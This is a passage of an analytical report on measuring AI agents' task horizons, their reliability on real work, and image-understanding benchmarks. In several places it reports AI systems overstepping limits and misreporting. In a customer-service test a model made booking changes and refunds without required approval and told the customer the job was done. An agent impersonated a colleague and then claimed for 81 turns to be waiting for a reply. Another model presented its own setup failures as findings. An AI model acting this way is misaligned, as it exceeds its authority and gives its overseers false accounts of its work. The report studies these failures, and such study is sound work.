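This explains the shape of the trend but not its speed. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. No developer increases its computing power ninetyfold every four months. If the model is right, most of the recent fall in errors must have come from other sources, such as better algorithms and more reinforcement learning.

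Under the model, the 50% horizon should also be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon, whatever the error rate, because ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 is 3.1. The two horizons that tdo relayed for GPT-5 differ by a factor of 5.5. For Opus 4.6 the factor is about 10, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes.

The gap is wider partly because tasks of the same length aren't equally hard. If an agent makes few errors in familiar programming languages and many in obscure ones, it will fail some short tasks and finish some very long ones, so its success falls more gradually with length than the step model predicts. Under that model, an agent with a 16-hour horizon should finish 84% of 4-hour tasks and 6% of 64-hour tasks. On METR's curve, with a typical slope, the figures are 77% and 23%.

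Part of the gap may also come from the curve fitting. When METR removed Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours, while its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, so the gap shrank from a factor of 10 to less than 5. METR's other reasonable curves raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%, and Moss's title calls the published 80% horizons "an order of magnitude off". METR's data determine the 80% horizon less well than the 50% one, even though the 80% figure sounds more practical. Kwa calls the 80% horizon something of an afterthought, since METR reads both horizons off the same two-parameter curve.

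Holding agents to a fixed success rate, whatever the level, may also be unfair to them, since people fail at long projects too. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post that measures agents relative to people, argues that METR's fixed rates probably understate progress for this reason. It estimates that agents will reach human-level horizons in software between early and late 2026, depending on the human baseline. The horizon in its title is about 840,000 years, and the author accepts that such estimates are quite sensitive to the baseline.

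### Mistakes that spread and mistakes that agents repair

The steps in a real task aren't independent, so *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) recommends using the step model, which assumes they are, as a baseline for comparison. If an agent succeeds at a certain kind of repair 80% of the time, the model predicts that it will complete four in a row about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). If it completes all four only 10% of the time, something about the longer job is making the individual repairs harder.

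The simple model assumes that an agent's error rate stays constant through a task. ChainSWE, a benchmark of 304 software bugs arranged in 100 chains, tests this directly. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from a correct version of the program, but only 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier changes. The error rate therefore rose from 41% to 64%. Because these rates are per bug, the rise can't simply reflect the larger number of chances to fail. Nearly half of the later failures, 318 of 663, were on bugs that the same systems could fix from a clean start.

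A single early mistake can also make all the later steps useless. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. It may have made no further errors during that time, but it had no chance of success.

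The same researchers examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the agents' own records contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Claude, an AI model, did the classification. The sample also contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents notice a mistake, fix it and succeed.

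Correcting mistakes can greatly extend an agent's horizon. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong but notices and repairs 90% of those mistakes without using extra steps. Only 0.1% of its steps then leave an uncorrected error, and its 50% horizon is 693 steps instead of 69. If it learns to repair 95%, the horizon doubles to nearly 1,400 steps, even though it still gets 1% of its steps wrong. A rising horizon can therefore reflect better error correction as well as fewer errors, and METR's figure doesn't separate the two.

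### One success in five, or five out of five

Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed pass^k. If every attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

If attempts are independent, an agent with a 50% success rate has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and a 3% chance of succeeding all five times (pass^5). Pass@k matters when results are easy to check. A mathematician with a program that verifies proofs can run the agent five times and keep a proof that passes. An airline whose agent changes passengers' bookings needs something closer to pass^k, because a wrong booking has consequences before anyone looks at it. Kwa thinks that for some jobs where errors are serious and hard to spot, automation is only worthwhile if the agent succeeds at least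 98% of the time.

METR's results show that repeated attempts at a task are far from independent. Agents got the same result every time on 83% of tasks, whereas Nguyen and Fithian calculated that they would do so on about 60% if the attempts were independent.

GPT-5 always finished about a third of its two-hour tasks and always failed another third. If it has a 50% chance on each attempt at the rest, its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (pass@5) is only about 66%, and its chance of succeeding all five times (pass^5) is about 34%. Retrying is therefore less useful than the simple formula suggests, but the agent is much more dependable on the tasks it can do, which the horizon does not identify.

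### Is human time a measure of difficulty?

Many readers take METR's chart to be about far more than software tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople sharing it online, often suggesting that AI may soon replace much of the world's office work.

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, written soon after the chart first appeared in 2025, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis praise METR's tasks but object to the chart's vertical axis. They argue that the time a person takes depends on too many things to measure how hard a task is for a machine. Counting the words in a passage, for example, takes longer if the passage is longer or if the reader doesn't know how the script separates words. They also ask where songwriting should go on the chart, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon, while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for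 half a decade. They call GPT-4's 4-minute horizon arbitrary because, in their view, someone could put together one reasonable set of tasks averaging 30 seconds and another averaging 20 minutes, and GPT-4 might score 50% on both.

The time it takes to complete a software task with precise instructions varies much less than the time it takes to write a song, which can be an afternoon or five years. METR found that most single timings are within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, which is a wide margin but far smaller than the range for songs. METR's rules should also exclude tasks that take long only because they repeat something easy.

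The objection about GPT-4 has held up better. GPT-4's horizon lies in a range where Nguyen and Fithian later found that the time a task takes humans has little to do with its difficulty, so tasks averaging 4 minutes and tasks averaging 20 could well have been about equally hard for the model. But they found that human time predicts difficulty well over METR's full range, from seconds to 30 hours. Marcus and Davis therefore go too far, at least for software tasks of the kind METR tests, when they conclude that nobody can use the chart to make meaningful predictions.

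The case against the task-length figure is stronger for tasks outside the range it was measured on. Kwa reports that time horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak link between how long video-understanding tasks take humans and how often AI succeeds at them. Even within software, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs. Price should be a decent guide to the hours a job takes, and Kwa does not know why it did not predict success.

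METR has conceded much of this. In its March note, it calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for what models find difficult, and Kwa agrees that the measure doesn't suit every collection of tasks. Kwa still defends the long-run growth rate and the rough date when the horizon reaches a month of work, but gives less weight to any particular model's horizon.

Task length is also harder to interpret when the axis extends to months or years, because all of METR's original tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. A three-year horizon might mean that an agent can do a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. Kwa says there is no right answer as to which of these it means, because none of the tasks involves going back and forth with a person.

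## From test tasks to real work

Unlike METR's original tasks, an ordinary job comes with incomplete instructions. Many of the rules are unwritten and known only to colleagues, and it may take months to find out whether a decision was good. An agent that finishes a week-long test task may therefore be far from ready for a week of real work. In November 2026, OpenAI, METR and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, all published measurements relevant to this gap.

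### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

On 18 November, OpenAI released *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which covers the coding agents that its research staff use. OpenAI estimated how often the agents finished researchers' tasks without human intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

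Researchers wanted these tasks done anyway, so nobody picked them for being easy to score, but someone still has to decide whether the agent succeeded. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), which preceded the November comparison, an AI agent sorted work sessions into successes and failures, and OpenAI dropped those with an uncertain outcome. That rule tends to remove work that is slow or difficult to judge. OpenAI updated its method for November, but if it kept this rule, the newer figures describe the part of its researchers' work that is easier to check.

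"Without anyone stepping in" is also a strict standard. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, an unaided success rate of 35% would mean that agents and researchers together finished over 70% of such tasks. Press coverage has blurred the distinction between failing a task and needing help with it. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents fail 75% of one kind of complex coding task, when OpenAI had estimated that they complete 25% of those tasks unaided.

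The 25% estimate is for inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The estimate for monitoring training runs for problems is 79%, and both cover 1 August to 18 October. On METR's curve, with its typical slope of 0.6, success would fall from 79% to 25% if tasks became sixteen times as long, so the kind of task can matter as much as a very large difference in length. The need for judgement does not readily explain the gap, because a computer can test serving code and agents still do badly at it. The serving tasks may be longer, or they may depend more on software that exists only inside OpenAI.

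OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March can't be attributed to better agents alone. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that people may have become better at choosing what to hand over, which would mean the rise overstates progress. But the rise would understate progress if people gave agents harder work as they came to trust them more. OpenAI's September report offers some evidence of this shift to harder work, as it found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks than before. High-level planning was still a tiny share of the agents' output.

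A success rate on delegated tasks also leaves out work that nobody delegates. Anthropic publishes a figure that includes this work. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, weighted by the time people would need. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. Claude itself produced some of the ratings behind the figure, which is a reason for caution.

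### A week on the benchmark, two or three hours at the office

Faisal reported that recent models can finish tasks about a working week long on METR's suite, while OpenAI's agents fail more often than not at tasks a tenth as long. METR's formula can put the two results on the same scale. The calculation below uses the logarithmic midpoint of each band (2.8 and 5.7 hours), assumes a slope of 0.6, and solves for the task length at which unaided success would be 50%. The slope is a reasonable guess because the drop in success from the shorter band to the longer one implies about 0.7 in March and 0.5 in October.

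| Length of delegated task | Unaided success, March | Implied 50% horizon | Unaided success, October | Implied 50% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 42 minutes | 46% | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 38 minutes | 35% | 2 hours 46 minutes |

Agents at OpenAI therefore had a working horizon of roughly two and a half hours in October, about a sixteenth of the 40 hours on METR's tasks. But over the seven months the implied horizon doubled every 4.0 months in the shorter band and every 3.3 months in the longer one, on either side of METR's estimate of 3.6 months. A sixteenfold gap is four doublings, or a little over 14 months at METR's rate. GPT-5, released 14 months before October 2026, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original suite.

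The match is surprisingly close for such rough data, and it could be partly due to changes in what researchers delegate. Still, it fits the idea that an agent's horizon is shorter by a large factor on real work but grows at a similar rate.

Some of that factor probably comes from differences in method rather than in what agents can do. METR times newcomers to a project, so if OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a task OpenAI puts at three hours might take one of METR's contractors twelve, which would account for two of the four doublings. METR also tunes the scaffold to each model it tests, while researchers use whatever model and settings they have at hand. And if a researcher steps in ten minutes into a run, OpenAI counts the run as a failure, even if the agent would have recovered by itself.

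Another explanation is that the instructions at work are incomplete. An agent may follow a request literally and still produce something its user can't accept, because it lacks information that everyone in the team takes for granted. An automatic check wouldn't catch this unless somebody had written the unspoken requirement into it.

### Passing the tests and satisfying the reviewer

Programming offers the clearest evidence of unspoken requirements, because the maintainers of open-source projects decide which changes to accept. A new function may pass every test and still duplicate an existing one or make the code harder to read. SWE-bench, for years the best-known programming benchmark, takes real problems from such projects and scores solutions by running tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to a METR note from March reporting that many solutions that pass SWE-bench would not be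 merged into the project's main version.

In October 2026, the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that applies the stricter standard by grading AI-written changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's own comparison. Maintainers also reject many changes written by people, so 100% is not the right point of comparison. Even so, a manager who had seen only the week-long horizon would probably have expected more than half of the changes to be acceptable.

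The same problem is easier to see in customer service. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a test at Microsoft in which a traveller who has booked a hotel suite for $1,450 asks for a deluxe room instead, a change that requires a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 attempts, the model, Qwen3.8-27B, changed the room without approval, refunded money, marked the ticket as solved and told the traveller that everything was done. A satisfied customer would have rated this highly, but ThinkingBox caught the error because it checks the records the agent leaves behind.

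The two researchers then used the same check as a reward in training. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning on other tasks, the model left that booking untouched in all 20 attempts. Across a benchmark of 507 tasks, the number it got right in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. So at least some of the gap between test tasks and real work closes quickly once someone turns an unwritten or neglected rule into a check a computer can run. But each rule takes effort to convert, and even the trained model got only 21% of the tasks right every time.

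### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Epoch AI tested models more directly, on its own staff's work. Its Epoch Automation Reports consist of tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Graders mark the output by hand against the list of requirements that Epoch would apply to a person's work. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

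*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November results for six models. None met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

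An average of 82% is further from automation than it sounds. If a piece of work has ten requirements and a model independently meets each one 82% of the time, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. A model at 65% would do so about 1% of the time. Real requirements are neither independent nor equally hard. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, an account of an October round of the test, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that models may earn their points on the easier ones. For instance, a model can suggest promising research directions but struggle to turn one into an experiment that somebody could run.

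GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A careful junior researcher might also set the limit too low, but would probably wonder why a fifth of the answers were missing. In a design task, Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style to work from but still produced a chart with too much information.

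In the November round, models working on research tasks tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. This last failing may matter most for autonomy, because an agent that works alone for a week must repeatedly judge whether its work is good enough, and one that consistently overrates its drafts will stop too early.

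The averages from this test are a poor guide to how fast models are improving. In October the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points in a few weeks, while OpenAI's gained nothing. Epoch also removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch has partly automated that step in its own daily work. Removing such tasks keeps the test difficult, but a model's average can then stay the same while the number of tasks it can take over grows.

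The choice of jobs also affects the ranking. The research firm SemiAnalysis built its GDPx benchmark from 206 tasks in fields such as law, biology and chip design, written with the help of 14 specialised partners. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Kan and colleagues left out government and real estate because they expect the best models to matter less there. Lee found a similar split one generation earlier, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 on Epoch's overall index by 166 to 164, but trailed it in software engineering by 164 to 167. The overall index is therefore little help in choosing a model for a particular job.

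### Designing evaluations and rating arguments

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR included tasks chosen because they require judgement. In one, a model has to design a new evaluation of AI systems. To do this well, it has to decide what is worth measuring, anticipate how a system might score highly without having the ability being tested, and keep the evaluation cheap enough to run.

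METR's researchers scored the proposals and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. But the ratings had risen within a year from clearly below METR's bar to borderline. The count of useful proposals doesn't reflect this improvement, because it stays at zero until quality reaches the bar. Saturated tests have the opposite problem: they miss improvement once scores are near the maximum.

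In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had probably used the same material before, since one of the five tasks in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 drew on a dataset of conceptual arguments that raters had scored (METR, 2026). Such arguments have no correct score, so a model's ratings can only be compared with those of people who have thought about them. A lower score might therefore mean that a model reasons worse, or partly that its standards differ from theirs. This ambiguity is smaller for the proposed evaluations, because METR's staff would have to use them.

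Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who co-wrote AI as Normal Technology, welcomed the move towards more creative tests. He wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

### Whether the help saves time

An agent doesn't have to work unaided to be worth using. Suppose a task would take a researcher a time T, the agent succeeds with probability p, and the researcher spends a time c writing the instructions and checking the result. If the agent fails, the researcher starts again from scratch. Delegating then costs c + (1 − p)T on average, which is less than T whenever

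c < pT

At a 23% success rate, giving an agent a three-hour task saves time only if instructing it and checking its work take less than 41 minutes. At 46%, the limit is 83 minutes. The formula assumes that the researcher notices every failure and has other things to do while the agent runs. It also counts a failed attempt as worthless, which is too harsh when the agent has done most of the job. But it shows how AI help can slow people down. If they know their code so well that T is short, and have to check everything carefully, c can easily exceed pT.

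That may have happened in METR's best-known experiment, a randomised trial in early 2025. Experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

That result is now out of date. In its February 2026 update, METR said that newer models speed developers up materially, but that the same kind of trial could no longer measure by how much. Some developers declined to take part, or held back tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to do it without AI. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks where AI would have helped most, and the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data suggested. Many developers had also started to run several agents at once, and the time taken per task doesn't capture that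 gain. If a developer has four agents working on four tasks for three hours, each task takes three hours, but the developer finishes all four in that time.

At OpenAI this way of working is now normal. The Rundown AI reports that more than two thirds of the researchers average a daily peak of at least four agents running at once, and that in October each researcher's agents ran for a combined average of 5.7 eight-hour days per day. EconoTimes puts the median researcher's use at $2,400 a day at list prices. These figures measure activity and don't show how much of the output was good.

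OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. They clearly value the agents, but their answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence of how much time the agents save. Developers in METR's 2025 trial were also convinced, wrongly, that AI was helping them work faster. Even METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which had far better access, had to use results on clearly defined tasks to measure how much progress had sped up.

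### Is judgement behind, or on a different path?

One interpretation is that judgement improves along the same path as other capabilities, but later. On this view, agents in late 2026 handle real research work about as well as they handled benchmark tasks in the summer of 2025, and are further behind on open-ended work. The growth in OpenAI's success rates supports the first part, while METR's ratings of AI-designed evaluations and the chart-making that Epoch has stopped testing support the second. OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One of them had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

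On the other reading, judgement is a separate ability, and the trend in task length is weak evidence of progress in it. The argument is that reinforcement learning needs quick scoring, but a decision to pursue one research direction over another might take six months to prove right or wrong, and even then nobody knows how the alternative would have gone. Developers could let models grade each other's decisions, but a model that prefers its own work to better work by people would give poor training feedback. The same OpenAI researchers who praised Codex's contribution complained about agents' research judgement and "AI slop".

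Much of the evidence for a common path comes from tasks that are messy but still have a findable outcome, such as fixing a training run or getting a program to work. The first reading looks right for these tasks, and ThinkingBox shows one way developers can speed up the process. There is much less evidence about deciding what is worth doing. The best available is METR's ratings, but they cover one kind of task over one year, and a move from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline" isn't measured in units that would give a doubling time.

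If judgement is simply lagging, METR's staff should start to find AI-designed evaluations they want to use, probably within a year or so. If it is a separate ability, the ratings could stay at borderline even as agents reach 200-hour tasks on METR's chart.

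## Understanding images: expert-level answers and elementary mistakes

An assistant that books a trip from a screenshot must first read the dates in the image. The best models of late 2026 score about as high as the strongest human experts on university-level questions with pictures. But models of the same generation also miscount objects and misread short words that most adults would get right at a glance. The way images are fed into the models partly explains these mistakes.

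### How an image becomes a list of vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. Most systems cut an image into a grid of small square patches. A separate neural network, the vision encoder, turns the patches into vectors that also encode each patch's position and surroundings. Another layer converts these into the kind of vector the language model uses for words. The model then processes the image and the question as one sequence, and can draw on any part of it while writing the answer.

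Every extra vector takes computing time, so developers limit how many an image may use. In *See, Think, Use*, Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested a small open model, InternVL3.5-8B, in a setting that divides an image into up to six tiles of 448 by 448 pixels and adds a thumbnail of the whole. Each tile gets 256 vectors, as does the thumbnail, for a maximum of 1,792, and each vector covers a square of 28 by 28 pixels. Another setting, which needs less computing, allows at most 256 vectors for the whole image. To fit that limit at 28 by 28 pixels per vector, a 12-megapixel phone photo would have to shrink nearly eightfold in each direction, and a letter 20 pixels tall would end up less than 3 pixels tall.

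The encoder can also lose detail when it compresses a patch into a single vector. It learns to keep whatever helped with its training examples, which often pair pictures with captions. A caption such as "a bunch of keys on a table" does little to train it to keep the number of keys.

Ding and colleagues measured how much the limit matters by giving another small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, 191 questions about small objects in large pictures. Changing only the number of vectors per image, from at most 256 to between 1,024 and 2,560, raised the share of correct answers from 59.2% to 82.7%.

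### Seeing, reasoning and using what was seen

Suppose a bakery's bar chart shows daily bread sales rising from 40 to 60 and cake sales rising from 80 to 110, and someone asks which grew by the larger percentage. The answer is bread, by 50% against 37.5%. A model that misreads the 60 as 50 will calculate 25% for bread and answer "cake". A model that reads all four bars correctly but compares the absolute increases, 20 and 30, will also answer "cake". The first error is in perception and the second is in reasoning, but a benchmark that scores only the final answer marks both simply as wrong. It would also give credit to a model that ignored the chart and guessed, which would be right half the time.

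Ding and colleagues separate these causes with extra questions. They replace the image with an accurate written description, and if the model still fails, its reasoning is at fault. They also ask it to draw a box around every instance of the relevant object, which tests whether it has found them.

This procedure revealed another kind of failure, in which a model detects what is in the image but gives the answer that would normally be true of the object. Some of the test pictures show altered versions of familiar things, such as an animal with an extra leg. Qwen3-VL-8B drew the right number of boxes on 28.6% of these counting questions but gave the right answer on only 4.2%. Its answer changed along with its boxes in only 10.9% of pairs of original and altered pictures. Showing the model its own boxes before asking the question raised that to 60.9%.

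The leading systems are far stronger than Qwen3-VL-8B, but they sometimes make the same kind of mistake. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-6 Astra, on an image of a comic-style speech bubble containing the letters "cirto". All four answered "grito", Spanish for "shout", on all three attempts. That is a plausible word for such a bubble, and a helpful correction if the user wanted one, but the task was to report the text in the picture.

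### The rise and saturation of MMMU

MMMU, released in 2023, has been the standard test of image understanding that requires specialist knowledge. Its 11,500 university-level questions cover 30 subjects, and a question might show a circuit diagram, a medical scan or a historical map. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 69.1% in 2024, according to systems-analysis.ru's *MMMU-Pro Benchmark*.

Part of such a score had little to do with images. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models could reach 42.9% on MMMU without any pictures. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues) revised the test by removing the questions that text-only models could answer, adding more answer options and putting some questions inside the image, where a model had to read them. Scores fell by 16.8 to 26.9 percentage points, and GPT-4o dropped to about 52%.

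Models made up the lost ground within about a year. The clearest record is Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026), which lists 93 results. Accuracy rose from 64.0% for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to 87.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025. Ten months later, in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 90.6%, only three points higher. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because it is saturated. The newest models score no higher on a separate leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark*, which lists GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon at 89% each.

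Scores from different testers shouldn't go on the same line. LLM Reference's *MMMU Pro* gives Gemini 3 Pro 81.0% in Google's own test, 6.5 points below Vals AI's figure for the same model. One likely reason is that Vals AI used a version with four answer options, where guessing earns 25%. (Qwen 3.5 Plus managed 22.8%, which probably says more about cut-off or unreadable answers than about its eyesight.)

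Vals AI concludes that the leading models have slightly overtaken the best human experts, whose scores ranged from 76.2% to 88.6%. Those experts took the original MMMU rather than the revised test, so the comparison is rough. But Chen and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on the original, which is also above the experts' range. The model also beat the human baseline of 80.5% on a benchmark of reasoning about scientific charts, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro*.

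Averages like these can hide errors that matter a lot to users. One wrong digit in a financial table makes a description useless but barely changes a score averaged over many details. *PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives a description zero if it gets any essential fact wrong. Each image has 3.9 essential facts on average, so a model that independently got each one right 90% of the time would score zero on about a third of the images. The best model tested reached 70.1%, and GPT-4o only 12.6%.

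### Questions that people find easy

BabyVision tests much more basic visual skills than MMMU. Chen and colleagues drew on children's textbooks and developmental tests to write 388 questions about following a line through a tangle, finding the odd one out or matching a shape to its shadow. Adults scored 94.1%. Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 92.8% on MMMU, scored 49.7% and trailed six-year-olds by about 20 points in a pilot study. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reported that no model got more than 20.5% right on counting stacked 3D blocks, while people got them all right.

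By November 2026 the best models had become much more accurate on elementary questions, and researchers had begun to ask whether they were right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) started from the mistakes that people post on social media when a new model comes out. Its 544 prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change the details but keep the logic. More than half of the prompts include an image. In one, the model must look at a group of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them.

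The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also use a stricter score, the chance that a model answers every prompt in a family correctly on all four attempts, which takes 16 correct answers out of 16. On that score the same five models average 85.8%, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 92.4%.

GPT-6.2 Astra answers correctly 97.8% of the time on a single try, and its mistakes are concentrated on a few prompts that it gets wrong almost every time. Allowing it four attempts at a prompt instead of one raises its success rate by just 0.1 points. Its chance of giving 16 correct answers in a row is much higher than the 70% expected if its mistakes were scattered at random. Weaker models are more erratic. GPT-6 Luna's success rate rises from 74.8% to 85.4% when it gets four tries.

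Kelly and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Fable 5.2, sort the wrong answers of all 18 models by cause. It attributed 73% of them to visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting made up 23%. A second AI model chose the same cause in 84% of cases. Visual errors are common partly because 58% of the prompts include an image, but the figures also imply that a wrong answer was at least about twice as likely on a prompt with an image as on one without. People, by contrast, did better on visual questions (84% correct) than on mathematics and rule-following (76%), though they were tested on a larger pool of candidate questions.

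Scores are much lower on HumanSightBench, a set of 2,876 questions that Su and colleagues at ByteDance and several Chinese universities published in the same month. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the eight models tested, solved only 65.6% of them, even though a model gets credit if any one of three attempts is right. It solved 89.9% of the questions about recognising shapes but only 27.5% of the counting questions (36 out of 131), and no other model did better at counting.

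At least some of the counting questions are not easy for people either. One is to count the rings in a picture that have the same colour as a marked ring. There are 106, and GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121. Su and colleagues gave their human reviewers 60 seconds per question, so a reviewer would have needed to find almost two matching rings a second.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), published in October, uses 522 questions about what a scene implies, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why somebody stopped running after a bus. People answered 93.1% of the questions correctly, and GPT-6 Astra answered 53.6% correctly. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 failed attempts by cause and attributed 53% to perception, 41% to a failure to infer something the scene doesn't show, and 5% to faulty logic.

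They had rejected any question whose answer would be obvious from a close-up, so it is surprising that perception still caused most of the failures. But they define perception broadly, to include judging whether one object is large enough to hold another and whether two things that overlap in the picture are at the same depth. The 53% therefore isn't directly comparable with the 73% from Humanity's First Exam.

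### How the choice of questions affects the gap

If a person and a model each answer 90% of 1,000 questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, the person will be right and the model wrong on about 90 questions. On a benchmark made up of only those 90, the person would score 100% and the model 0%, although the two are equally accurate on the full set.

The new tests use milder versions of this filter. Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and they checked the variants in a similar way. They also dropped a prompt and its variants if fewer than three in four people could solve the original. Su and colleagues required three people to agree on the right answer, then removed questions that models had already mastered. Both sets of scores therefore describe performance where models are weak, and don't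 mean that GPT-6 Astra miscounts three quarters of the things users ask it to count.

The filter probably distorts Humanity's First Exam less. Of the 18 models in its main results, 16, including all the strongest, came out after Kelly and colleagues had finished collecting prompts, so nobody wrote the prompts to trip those models up. The newer models' answers did have some influence later, when Kelly and colleagues audited the families for flaws and dropped one variant from each, often the one that models most frequently got right. The newer models may also share weak spots with the older ones. Su and colleagues don't name the models they used for screening or give the cut-off. If they used GPT-6 Astra or a closely related model, the screening itself lowered GPT-6 Astra's score, and nobody outside the project can tell by how much.

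Selection can't easily explain the whole gap, though. Chen and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both describe choosing questions for clarity and human agreement, not for whether models fail them. Both still found that the best model scored at least 39 points below people.

The human scores need the same scrutiny. Individual people were right 90.8% of the time on the original questions kept in Humanity's First Exam, which is lower than the top five models' single-try scores on the full set. Before Kelly and colleagues removed the questions that people found hard and those with other flaws, the human score was 80.3%. Each person answered an original question once, with no variants or repeats, so there is no human score to compare with the models' 85.8% on the stricter test. Many people would make at least one mistake on 16 questions in a row without a calculator.

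So the exam shows that the best models and people make mistakes on different kinds of questions, but not that the models are worse than people at elementary ones. Someone who relies on such a model will tend to expect mistakes in long calculations, where it rarely makes them, and to trust its answers to elementary questions, such as one about a row of coffee mugs, even though it sometimes gets these wrong.

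### Why longer reasoning helps less with images

Most leading models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and users or developers can choose its length. Kelly and colleagues compared high and low settings on the same prompts. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the high setting raised the strict score on mathematical and rule-following tasks from 55.1% to 97.5%, but on vision tasks only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Across 18 models, it raised object-counting scores by an average of 1.9 points.

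One explanation is the way models take in images. When a problem is in words, the prompt contains everything needed to solve it, and the model can reread it, try another approach and catch a mistake. The vectors for an image are fixed before the reasoning starts. The model can consult them again as it writes, but if the encoder blurred two overlapping keys into one, more text can't separate them. For the same reason, Qwen3-VL-8B gained nothing from step-by-step reasoning on the small-object questions where extra vectors had helped so much. But on a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, reasoning raised its accuracy from 39.8% to 70.6%, while extra vectors raised it only to 42.2%.

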